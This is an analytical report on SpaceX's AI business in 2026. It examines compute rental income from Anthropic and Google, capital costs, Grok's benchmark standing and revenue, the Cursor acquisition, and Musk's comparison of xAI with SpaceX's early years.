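Subtracting Anthropic's rent and the advertising leaves $1.99 billion. Some of this came from Google and other tenants, and the rest from Grok, X and Cursor. The table gives two extreme ways to divide it.

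| $ billion | Lowest estimate of rent | Highest estimate of rent |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Rent from other customers | 0 | 1.37 |
| Advertising on X | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Grok, X subscriptions, data licenses and Cursor | 1.99 | 0.62 |
| **Rent as a share of revenue** | **67%** | **85%** |

The first column assumes that only Anthropic paid rent. The second assumes that subscriptions and data licenses earned no more than in the second quarter, about $0.42 billion, and that Cursor added $0.2 billion in its seven weeks as part of SpaceX. The $0.2 billion is based on a guess that Cursor takes in about $1.5 billion a year.

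The real share is probably between the two. SpaceX named wider use of Grok as one cause of the growth, along with the rental agreements and the purchase of Cursor. Google's full fee did not start until October, so it can't have contributed much.

Grok, X and Cursor therefore brought in between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion, including advertising. The segment spent $2.4 billion on research and development in the first quarter. If it spent at least that much in the third quarter, even $2.5 billion would barely have covered the research, with little or nothing left to run X and serve Grok's users. Without rental income, the AI segment would almost certainly have made a large operating loss.

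### What the new machines will cost

The segment spent $16.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. Almost none of that spending had been counted as an operating cost yet. It will be counted as depreciation once SpaceX starts using the equipment.

If SpaceX spreads the cost evenly, equipment that lasts five years adds one twentieth of its price to costs each quarter, so $16.4 billion of equipment adds $0.82 billion. SpaceX depreciates servers over five to six years and data-center infrastructure over at least 20, but it does not say how it divided the quarter's spending between them. The table therefore shows results under several assumptions.

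| Assumed useful life | Added cost per quarter |
|---|---|
| Three years for everything | $1.37 billion |
| Five years for everything | $0.82 billion |
| Six years for everything | $0.69 billion |
| Five years for three quarters of the spending, 20 years for the rest | $0.67 billion |

Each of these figures is larger than the quarter's operating profit of $0.43 billion. If nothing else changed, depreciation on three months of purchases would put the segment back into loss. Capital expenditure over the first nine months of 2026 was about $40 billion, which would add $2.0 billion of depreciation a quarter over a useful life of five years.

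But SpaceX is buying many of these machines for tenants who have already agreed to pay for them. Anthropic's move to the full fee adds about $4.3 billion a quarter, and Google's full fee adds up to $2.8 billion. SpaceX will have to pay for more electricity and staff, but the new rent is likely to exceed the new costs. The segment's profit should therefore grow in late 2026 and early 2027 if SpaceX delivers the capacity on time.

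The danger comes later. SpaceX will be recording depreciation on these servers until about 2031, whereas both large tenants can leave in 2027.

The expansion also requires far more cash than the segment earns. Gerut reports that analysts expect SpaceX's total capital expenditure to grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. She puts the 2025 debt at $50.7 billion, more than double the $22.0 billion in the audited accounts, so the forecast may use a broader definition of debt. Even so, SpaceX would be borrowing heavily to build data centers whose tenants had promised only a few months of rent.

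### Musk's six-month payback

Musk's answer to this problem is that the machines pay for themselves very quickly. On 20 October he told analysts that a "six-month payback period" was "not impossible" in 2027 (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). If a machine did earn back its purchase price in six months, a tenant who left after a year would do little harm.

In early November Musk told an investment conference that SpaceX was getting $50 billion in annual revenue from an investment of $35 billion, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). That is a payback period of 8.4 months, not counting the cost of electricity, staff and repairs.

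The $50 billion is plausible, since Anthropic and Google would together pay about $48 billion a year at their full rates. The $35 billion is harder to check. The AI segment's capital expenditure from the start of 2024 to September 2026 was about $58 billion. The payback period is a little over seven months if tenants use half of what that money bought, and more than 14 months if they use all of it. Both results again leave out running costs. Musk's claim is optimistic but not absurd at current prices.

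Musk said that companies looking for compute had "hounded" SpaceX, and that customers were renewing contracts at higher prices per watt of capacity. Those prices may not last, because a business that recovers its investment in months attracts competitors, and SpaceX itself plans to add much more supply. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

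SpaceX has forecast that 10 gigawatts would earn it $300 billion to $500 billion, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. If tenants used half of SpaceX's capacity in the third quarter, they paid an annualized $24 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. To meet the forecast, prices would then have to rise while SpaceX multiplies the capacity it offers.

### Tenants who can leave

In November, venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that the notice periods favored SpaceX. He said that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel Anthropic's agreements and offer new ones at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow the building of data centers, which would make existing ones more valuable.

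Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, and that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. He was right, and the risk to SpaceX may be greater than Palihapitiya acknowledged. Slower construction would also hurt SpaceX. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned to pause approvals of new data centers, and Deutsche Bank's analysts warned of delays to SpaceX's projects in the state.

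A few days later, news emerged from a meeting between Anthropic executives and bank analysts that the company would not extend the agreements beyond mid-2027, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take back all the capacity, but he thought the opposite might happen. By 23 November he was saying that Anthropic could ask for another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). He also expected SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027.

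Neither side's account is reliable evidence of what Anthropic will do. The first is a secondhand report of a private meeting, and the second is a supplier's forecast about his customer. Each company also benefits from seeming not to need the other, since they will have to agree on a price for any renewal. The October agreements are better evidence, and they show that Anthropic wanted much more compute but would commit only until spring 2027.

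Anthropic has other suppliers. It plans to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, including with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX is less well protected, because its largest customer supplied over a third of its total revenue in the third quarter and owed 27.7% of what customers had yet to pay. Those figures are hard to reconcile with SpaceX's statement to the SEC in June that it was not substantially dependent on Anthropic.

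SpaceX could still be right that it would find new tenants easily, and in 2026 it probably would have. But if Anthropic left in 2027, SpaceX would need to replace $3.1 billion a month instead of $1.25 billion, while also trying to fill another 10 gigawatts.

Demand for this capacity ultimately has to come from people who use AI. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that businesses outside the technology sector will have to pay for it. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. EconoTimes also reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. If Gartner is even roughly right, some of those owners will lose the companies that rent from them. Anthropic and Google are AI developers, and their own customers would have to keep spending.

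### Why rent to rivals?

SpaceX presents the rental business as a way to pay for Grok. It wrote in its prospectus that the agreements let it earn money from part of its capacity while keeping the right to reassign that capacity to its own projects. It said the rest was enough to train and run its own models. Musk told analysts in October that he wanted to split the compute "50-50" between SpaceX's products and outside customers. He added that Grok Bot, an AI agent SpaceX launched in August, might end up using most of it.

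Others think SpaceX rented out the machines because it had no good use for them. In the first prospectus, SpaceX called the deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". It later changed the wording to "a portion of the compute capacity", which makes the rental sound more like a choice. xAI had also moved its model training to Colossus II before Anthropic took over the older site.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a technical reason for the rental that Bloomberg reported in June. SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away. The connection was too slow, the network equipment was aging, and the building contained several generations of Nvidia chips.

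These faults matter much more for training than for inference. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results after every step, so a slow link or a group of older chips holds up all the others. When it runs a finished model, a small group of chips can answer each request without waiting for the rest. Colossus 1 could therefore work well for serving Anthropic's subscribers even if it was poorly suited to training Grok.

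Constantin concludes that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it couldn't make the site work for Grok, not because it had capacity to spare. The technical problems made the site awkward for training, but they don't fully explain the decision. SpaceX could still have used it to serve Grok's users, as Anthropic does for Claude's, but Grok evidently didn't have enough paying users to make that worthwhile.

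The later contracts are harder to interpret. In October SpaceX gave up its right to reclaim Anthropic's capacity before spring 2027, a strange decision for a company that expected Grok to need it soon. But SpaceX was building so quickly that it could rent out more capacity and still have more for itself. Half of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts that Musk expected by the end of 2026 would be 1.25 to 1.5 gigawatts, more than both Colossus sites provided together when SpaceX published its prospectus. Musk's reported joke to his engineers about selling compute suggests he did not see the arrangement purely as a funding plan.

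SpaceX can begin to reverse the arrangement in January 2027, when the first of the two Anthropic agreements allows either side to give notice. Taking the capacity back for Grok would support Musk's account only if Grok had enough paying customers to replace Anthropic's rent.

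## How does Grok compare with its rivals?

In May 2026 Grok was well behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It nearly caught up in August, but in November Musk said his next model would not match Anthropic's best. Even in August, Grok was much further behind in users and income than in test scores.

### Test scores from May to August

In its prospectus, SpaceX called Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" and cited its results on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts write and check. SpaceX told investors that Grok had reached the frontier on this test within two years of its first release, sooner than other developers had reported. That claim was about an earlier model than Grok 4.3, which xAI released in April and was offering in May.

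The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a better picture of that model. It runs AI models through a series of tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Three of the tests are "agentic", meaning the model must carry out a task in several steps instead of answering a question. They cover office work (GDPval-AA), customer service at a bank (τ³-Banking) and software tasks done by typing commands (Terminal-Bench).

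Grok 4.3 ranked twelfth on the AA Intelligence Index with 53.2 points on 7 June, twelve days after Musk's posts, according to MEO Advisors' copy of the ranking (*AA Intelligence Index*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4, and GPT-5.5 had 60.2. Counting only each developer's best model, xAI came seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three Chinese companies.

Artificial Analysis revised the index on 16 June, which widened Opus 4.8's lead over Grok 4.3 from 8 points to 18. On the new scale, Opus 4.8 scored 56 and Grok 4.3 scored 38. Grok 4.3 was faster, taking 1.5 minutes per task compared with 6.4 minutes for Opus 4.8.

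The next two models did much better.

| Date | Grok model | Score | Leading rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June (old scale) | Grok 4.3 | 53.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | Claude Fable 5 | about 60 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and this was roughly fair. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it just behind Opus 4.8. Its Elo rating on office work, which comes from comparing models' answers in pairs, was 1543, against 1600 for Opus 4.8. On the usual Elo scale, that 57-point gap means Opus 4.8 would win about 58% of comparisons.

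Grok 4.5 also gave more correct answers than Grok 4.3 on a test of factual knowledge, but it gave more wrong ones too because it declined to answer less often. The share of correct answers rose from 35% to 52%. The hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly rather than declined, rose from 25% to 54%. Grok 4.5 therefore gave about 26 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 16 for Grok 4.3.

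OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all released new models by 16 July, as Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes, and Grok 4.5 dropped from fourth place to seventh at best.

Grok 4.6 brought SpaceX closest to the top, with Artificial Analysis scoring it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models. The improvement over Grok 4.5 was 5 points rather than the 7 in the table, because Grok 4.5's score had risen to 56 by then. Grok 4.6 also did well on a private test of long office projects, about level with Fable 5. Developers can't easily tune a model to questions they have never seen, so this result makes it less likely that SpaceX had simply prepared Grok for the public tests.

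### After August

Its rivals soon moved ahead again. On 9 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the index, according to Artificial Analysis.

The best evidence for the autumn comes from Musk, who was asked on X on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said it was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should be able to pass Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months. The Chinese article *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (roughly, "Just how strong can Grok 5 be?", 2026) reports the exchange and adds that several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta in early December.

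Musk had an incentive to praise his own model, so his admission is credible. But it doesn't show how large the gap is, and a model can be worse than Opus 5.5 and still be very good.

### How many people use Grok?

SpaceX says 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, about a fifth of the combined monthly users of X and Grok.

The count is a poor measure of Grok's popularity as a product because Grok is built into X, a social network that people open for other reasons. Someone who asks Grok to explain one post in a month counts as much as someone who works with it all day. The occasional user also hasn't chosen Grok over ChatGPT or Claude, since it was already on the screen.

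The number of paying users is more informative. Grok had 1.9 million subscribers of its own at the end of March, equal to 1.6% of the 117 million. Others got Grok through a paid X subscription but may have been paying mainly for X.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That is nearly seven times Grok's monthly figure. The real difference is larger, because a weekly count leaves out people who use ChatGPT less often. Most ChatGPT users also have to seek it out.

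In May, demand for Anthropic's coding tool and Opus models was so high that the company kept tightening usage limits, as Krietzberg describes, while xAI had a data center to spare.

### Coding and the purchase of Cursor

Businesses pay a lot for AI that writes software, and Grok was weak at it in the spring. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported on 22 April that xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to write code with Grok. Some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt it because rival tools worked better, and some of xAI's own staff were using Claude.

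The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't say how many employees preferred Claude. But these employees had free access to Grok, and the company's owner wanted them to use it. If they still preferred Claude, outside customers had little reason to choose Grok over it.

SpaceX had revealed its answer a day earlier, in an agreement with Cursor. SpaceX would supply computing capacity, the two companies would improve Grok together, and SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. SpaceX could therefore try the partnership before buying, but backing out would cost more than three times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

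SpaceX gave its reasons in the prospectus. Cursor's users produce a record of what they ask for, how they revise the result and how they design their software. This data is valuable for training because a computer can check code by running it against tests, so an AI developer can reward a model for code that works without paying a person to grade every answer. Cursor also gave Grok a way to reach programmers who already used Cursor's tool.

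Peers argued more bluntly in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI* that the reason for the deal was that Musk's own start-up couldn't catch up. He asked what SpaceX's shareholders had got for the $250 billion in stock that xAI cost them in February. The two explanations are consistent, since xAI would have needed Cursor's data less if it had already been good at coding.

The partnership produced results quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool, on three sets of programming tasks. Grok 4.5 scored 76, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code. It was cheaper, at about $2.50 per task compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5, partly because it used less than a third as many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write).

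In less than three months, Grok had gone from a tool that xAI's own staff avoided to one of the best. The score doesn't show whether those employees changed their minds, but they no longer had such an obvious reason to prefer Claude.

DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026) reports that by early December, less than four months after completing its purchase of Cursor, SpaceX had renamed it "Grok Build", which was already the name of SpaceX's own coding tool.

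### Grok Bot and the cost of agents

Grok Bot, the agent that SpaceX launched in August 2026, can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on 20 October that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September. Businesses were the fastest-growing group.

This is much better evidence of demand than the 117 million, because these people pay and come back every week. Meta's agent, Muse, attracted 10 million users within about six weeks of its September launch, but that figure isn't limited to paying or weekly active users.

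Grok Bot's popularity made it expensive to run. On 1 November an X user complained that their allowance had run out four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as Osmonbekov reports.

Agents cost more than chatbots because they work in many steps, and at each step the model reads the record of its work so far. Suppose a job takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 60,000 at the last, for a total of 930,000 across all 30 steps.

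At Grok 4.6's list price of $2 per million tokens, that much input would cost $1.86. SpaceX charges developers $0.50 per million for text the model has recently processed, which lowers the cost to about 56 cents. A short chatbot exchange, with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, costs half a cent. Even with that discount, the agent's job costs more than 100 times as much, not counting its output.

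SpaceX's costs differ from its list prices, but the ratio should be similar. A customer who gives the agent ten such jobs a day would use about $170 of computing a month at list prices. If that customer pays a fixed subscription, SpaceX earns nothing from the additional work. Musk told analysts that people were using Grok Bot more each week, which is a good sign for the product but probably lowers its margins.

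Meta has the same problem with Muse and expects to use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year. SpaceX could also fix Grok Bot's finances by lowering its costs, raising prices or tightening limits. Higher prices or tighter limits would test how much users value it.

### Income

Grok's revenue is harder to measure than its quality because SpaceX reports Grok's revenue together with X's. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to an article from The Information that Personal Learnings reposted. That was seven times the revenue of SpaceX's entire AI segment, which includes advertising on X.

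The segment's revenue, excluding rent and advertising, was at most about $2 billion in the third quarter, roughly a third of OpenAI's revenue two quarters earlier.

Low prices are part of the reason. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cost developers $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, while Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. For a job with a million tokens read and 200,000 written, SpaceX would receive $3.20 and Anthropic $10. Low prices can attract customers, but SpaceX would need about three times as many such jobs to earn as much.

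Musk came to see this as the main problem. In his November remarks to staff about revenue per chip, he also warned that a company that couldn't pay for its GPUs might "become a computer rental company". He has asked engineers to justify their use of expensive GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026).

The New York Times report of those remarks, published on 23 November, is also the original source of the claim that Musk renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". 24/7 Wall St. dates the renaming to August, and TechCentral.ie's *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (2026) says the new name lasted only briefly. SpaceX did not comment.

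The joke is stranger because it dates from August, when Grok 4.6 almost reached the top of the index and Musk publicly predicted that its successor would beat every other model. He may have been thinking of revenue when he wrote "compete", since Grok was doing well on the tests.

SpaceX has since narrowed its range of AI products. It ended its AI companions project in September and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, also called Macrohard, to work on Grok's core abilities. TechCentral.ie also dates the breakup of the Grok Imagine team to September, but The Information reported those layoffs in November, as they happened. The cuts suggest that Musk wanted fewer products and one model good enough to charge for.

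### Musk's forecasts and Grok 5

Musk often predicts when the next Grok will arrive and how good it will be, so readers can check his record. Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026) covers his predictions from March, and ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI* covers those from April. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives xAI's release target from June, and Mullick's *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (2026) gives the July schedule. The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September* covers a revenue forecast.

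| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Not out by 7 December |
| March 2026 | xAI catches up with its rivals by the end of 2026 | Close in August; behind Opus 5.5 in November |
| March | Digital Optimus ready for users around September | SpaceX moved engineers off the project |
| April | Grok 4.4 in early May, Grok 4.5 three weeks later | Grok 4.5 came on 8 July, about six weeks late |
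| June | A model with 1.5 trillion parameters in mid-June | Out on 8 July as Grok 4.5, about three weeks late |
| 28 July | Grok 4.6 around 7 August | Out by 12 August, about five days late |
| 13 August | Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks, better than all current models | No Grok model led the index on 9 September |
| August | AI brings in more than the rest of SpaceX by September | Correct: $7.6 billion against $7.0 billion in the third quarter |
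| 10 November | Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 in two or three months | Due between 10 January and 10 February 2027 |

Grok 4.4 seems never to have had a general release, since Artificial Analysis treats Grok 4.3 as the predecessor of Grok 4.5.

The release dates Musk predicted were usually too early, but not by much when a model was nearly finished. He was less reliable about models that were still months away and about how models would rank. The revenue forecast was right mainly because of the rent from Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about Grok.

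Musk's March forecast deserves more credit than the table suggests. He made it in reply to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had estimated that xAI was about seven months behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks after OpenAI released it. By that measure, xAI had closed most of the gap with OpenAI in five months, despite losing much of its pre-training team, but it then fell behind again.

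Musk predicted in March that by 2029 xAI would be so far ahead that observers would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second. In May, he posted far more cautious predictions for almost the same date.

Musk's expectations for Grok 5 have changed too. He once gave it about a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. In April 2026 he wrote that "Grok 5 is AGI". By November he hoped it would beat Opus 5.5.

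SpaceX told investors in May that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Musk had said in April that the site was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which model would become Grok 5. The 6-trillion-parameter model would be four times the size of Grok 4.5.

In August Musk said SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data the company had produced since its founding, hoping to make the model the world's best AI engineer. In December he said a team including former Starlink and Starship programmers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running the models. That work may explain part of the delay, and Musk expects new models to benefit from it gradually.

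Grok 5 is now more than eight months late, and its rivals have kept developing new models. In early December, people were sharing what they believed were test results from Claude Opus 5.6, although Anthropic had not confirmed them. Grok 5 could therefore surpass Opus 5.5 on Musk's schedule and still not be the best model available.

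## Does the comparison with SpaceX's early years hold?

Musk's post is right about the dates and the launch failures, but SpaceX had more support in 2008 than he suggests. Its history is a good reason not to assume xAI will fail after a few bad years, but a poor guide to whether Grok will catch up. Unlike Grok, SpaceX had slow rivals and a customer that wanted it to succeed.

### SpaceX from 2002 to 2008

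SpaceX and xAI both started in March, 21 years apart, so each event in SpaceX's early history has a matching date for xAI.

| Date | What happened at SpaceX | xAI at the same age |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Musk starts the company | March 2023 |
| May 2005 | No launch yet | May 2026, the month of Musk's posts |
| 24 March 2006 | The first Falcon 1 fails | March 2027 |
| 21 March 2007 | The second Falcon 1 reaches space but not orbit | March 2028 |
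| April 2008 | NASA signs a launch services contract | April 2029 |
| 2 August 2008 | The third Falcon 1 fails | August 2029 |
| 28 September 2008 | The fourth Falcon 1 reaches orbit | September 2029 |
| 23 December 2008 | NASA orders 12 cargo flights | December 2029 |

SpaceX's first three launches failed for different reasons, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX would not exist if this crucial early launch failed, Musk says*. In 2006 a corroded fitting leaked fuel, which caught fire about half a minute into the flight. In 2007 the rocket climbed to 289 kilometers before propellant sloshing in the upper stage's tank made it lose control. In August 2008 the first stage still had a little thrust after separation and hit the second stage. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, assembled a fourth rocket from the remaining parts and reached orbit eight weeks later with a dummy payload.

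The cargo order that December was worth about $1.6 billion, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Awards Space Station Commercial Resupply Services Contracts To SpaceX and Orbital*. NASA could order more flights, for a total of up to $3.1 billion, according to SpaceX's announcement in SpaceNews, *F9/Dragon Will Replace the Cargo Transport Function of the Space Shuttle* (2008).

Musk's statement that SpaceX had "achieved nothing of note" after three years is fair, since the company had not launched anything. Its plans were ambitious, though. *SpaceX to Tackle Fully Reusable Heavy Lift Launch Vehicle* reported plans for the much larger Falcon 9, at $27 million a flight, when SpaceX's first rocket was still "yet-to-fly".

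His claim that people had written SpaceX off as dead after six years is harder to accept. He didn't say who had done so, and NASA hadn't. The agency paid SpaceX $396 million between 2006 and 2011 to help develop a cargo rocket and capsule, according to the NASA cost analyst Zapata in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, and SpaceX put in $454 million of its own. In April 2008, after two failures, NASA also gave SpaceX a contract that made it eligible to launch NASA spacecraft. The contract guaranteed very little, since *NASA Awards Launch Services Contract to SpaceX* (2008) puts its potential value anywhere from $20,000 to $1 billion, but NASA would hardly have signed it with a company it considered finished.

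SpaceX did come close to collapse. On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that it "would not exist" if the fourth launch had failed. He was again replying to Peter Diamandis, who had recalled that SpaceX had money for only one more attempt. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Recalls SpaceX Nearly Failing After 3 Rocket Launches* (2026) adds that Diamandis had once tried to talk him out of starting the company, hoping Musk would fund the XPRIZE foundation instead.

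### The price of an attempt

Falcon 1 cost about $90 million to develop and Falcon 9 about $300 million. NASA checked both figures. The AI segment lost $17.4 million a day in 2025, so it lost more than the development cost of Falcon 1 in less than a week.

| SpaceX's early costs | Amount | Days of the AI segment's 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developing Falcon 1 | $90 million | 5 |
| The same, adjusted for inflation | $131 million | 8 |
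| Developing Falcon 1 and Falcon 9 | $390 million | 22 |
| The same, adjusted for inflation | $554 million | 32 |
| SpaceX's early spending, including eight flights | $800 million | 46 |

The inflation adjustments come from Payload's *Rocket Development Costs by Vehicle*. The $800 million is SpaceX's own figure, published by SpaceNews, and covers five flights of Falcon 1, two of Falcon 9 and one of the Dragon capsule. In the third quarter of 2026, the AI segment's capital expenditure averaged $179 million a day, more than the inflation-adjusted cost of developing Falcon 1.

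The market for AI could be far larger than the market for small rockets, so the difference in scale doesn't prove that Musk is spending too much on AI. Each company's costs relative to everyone else's matter more. NASA used a cost model to estimate that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion to develop Falcon 9 itself. SpaceX developed it for a fraction of that, which later let it charge less than its competitors.

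xAI has shown no similar advantage in building models. The AI segment spent $5.1 billion on research and development in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 Grok was still well behind the best models. Grok's prices are low, but a low price can also mean that a company is selling at a loss. Musk himself called the cost of running Grok Bot "unsustainably high".

### Rivals that don't stand still

SpaceX's prospectus says the company entered a launch industry marked by "decades of stagnation, risk aversion, and economically perverse cost structures". SpaceX has an interest in describing its old competitors this way, but launch prices support the description. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a launch on Taurus, an existing American rocket for small satellites with an unreliable record, cost about $50 million to $70 million. Falcon 1 cost about $7 million per launch, although it was a smaller rocket.

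A start-up in such a market could be two years late and still find its customers waiting. Grok's developers don't have that much time. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 fell from fourth place to seventh or lower on the Artificial Analysis index within eight days of its release.

xAI also can't count on outspending its competitors. Meta alone projected capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026, mostly for AI data centers, and its AI products had so far struggled to attract users, according to the version of AFP's May report that Free Malaysia Today published. The AI segment spent about $40 billion in the first nine months of the year.

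SpaceX also helps its rivals by renting them computers. 24/7 Wall St. points out that Anthropic and Google use the capacity to develop models that could increase their lead over Grok. In 2008, SpaceX wasn't helping its competitors this way, for example by selling engines to the makers of the Taurus rocket.

### Customers who want something else

NASA was a good customer for SpaceX when the company was struggling because it needed a way to get cargo to the space station after retiring the Space Shuttle, so it gained from every SpaceX success. Zapata calculated that by June 2017 NASA had paid SpaceX about $89,000 per kilogram delivered, compared with $135,000 for Orbital, its other supplier, and about $272,000 on the Shuttle.

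Anthropic and Google rent computers from SpaceX, but a much better Grok would take customers from them. Their rent shows that SpaceX can build data centers other companies want to use, but it is not evidence of demand for Grok.

The rent is still worth far more than NASA's support was. At about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, Anthropic's payments would match the value of NASA's entire first cargo order in 16 days. But NASA's contract ran for eight years, to the end of 2016, while Anthropic can leave in the spring of 2027. Anthropic may also find other suppliers, since Meta was reportedly in talks to lease it computing power for up to $10 billion over two years (Fortune, 2026).

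The Pentagon comes closer to NASA's role. xAI has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in July SpaceX was also in talks to provide the department with data-center capacity for running AI models. The Pentagon doesn't compete with Grok and may want several suppliers to survive, as NASA did. But Google and OpenAI have Pentagon contracts too, and the full $200 million would cover less than 12 days of the AI segment's 2025 loss.

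### Reaching orbit and reaching the frontier

A rocket must reach roughly 28,000 kilometers an hour to stay in a low orbit. That requirement didn't change between 2006 and 2008, so SpaceX's engineers could fix one fault at a time and know they were getting closer. When the fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit, no competitor could undo the achievement by launching a better rocket a month later.

An AI developer has to keep repeating its success. Grok 4.6 almost reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, but by November Musk was saying that its successor was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

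If xAI was still seven months behind in May 2026, as Wildeford had estimated in March, it would have to make 43 months' worth of progress in the next 36 to catch up by May 2029. That means improving 19% faster than its rivals, on average, which is difficult but quite possible, so Musk's request for three years looks reasonable. His promise in March to catch up by the end of 2026 was much bolder, since it required xAI to improve about 75% faster.

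xAI's target keeps moving, but the company can earn money from Grok without having the best model. Even the seventh-best AI model can do useful work at a low price, whereas a rocket that almost reaches orbit loses its customer's satellite. xAI may therefore never face a single decisive test like SpaceX's fourth launch.

### The case for patience

Musk's analogy is strongest as a caution against judging a company by its early failures. When success is rare and early failure is common, an early failure is weak evidence of how a company will end up.

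Suppose 10 of every 100 new rocket companies eventually succeed, and early launches fail at 80% of those 10 and 95% of the other 90. Early launches then fail at 8 companies that eventually succeed and about 86 that don't. A company with early failures therefore has about a 9% chance of success, barely below the 10% it started with. Anyone who wrote off SpaceX only because its first rockets failed gave those failures too much weight.

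Critics sometimes remained doubtful even after SpaceX's successes. The Smithsonian Magazine article appeared after the 2011 loss of a NASA satellite on a Taurus rocket, and it still described Musk's plans as "Mars fantasies". It also criticized SpaceX for dropping Falcon 1, the cheap small launcher its early military customers had backed, for more ambitious projects. The criticism was fair, because Falcon 1 flew only five times. But the larger rockets worked, and since 2023 SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass the world sends to orbit each year.

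SpaceX has also repeated the approach at a much higher cost. It spent $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025, and until recently it had lost every Starship upper stage or dropped it in the ocean. On its 15th flight, in November 2026, Starship put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit, and SpaceX caught the returning upper stage with its launch tower for the first time. Starship is a better precedent for xAI than Falcon 1 because it shows that Musk can sustain a long and very expensive series of failures until something works.

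A company can learn from repeated failures only if it can pay for the next attempt, and xAI is much better able to do that than SpaceX was in 2008. INDmoney puts SpaceX's cash and marketable securities at about $100 billion at the end of June 2026. SpaceX's capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by about $25 billion in the first half of the year, so the reserve would last two years at that rate. Its spending has risen since then, but so has its rental income.

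xAI has also shown some of SpaceX's talent for building quickly. It had the first Colossus cluster running in a converted factory after 122 days, according to Fortune. Part of that speed came at its neighbors' expense. xAI installed dozens of gas turbines to power the site, and civil rights groups protested that they worsened the air in a predominantly Black neighborhood.

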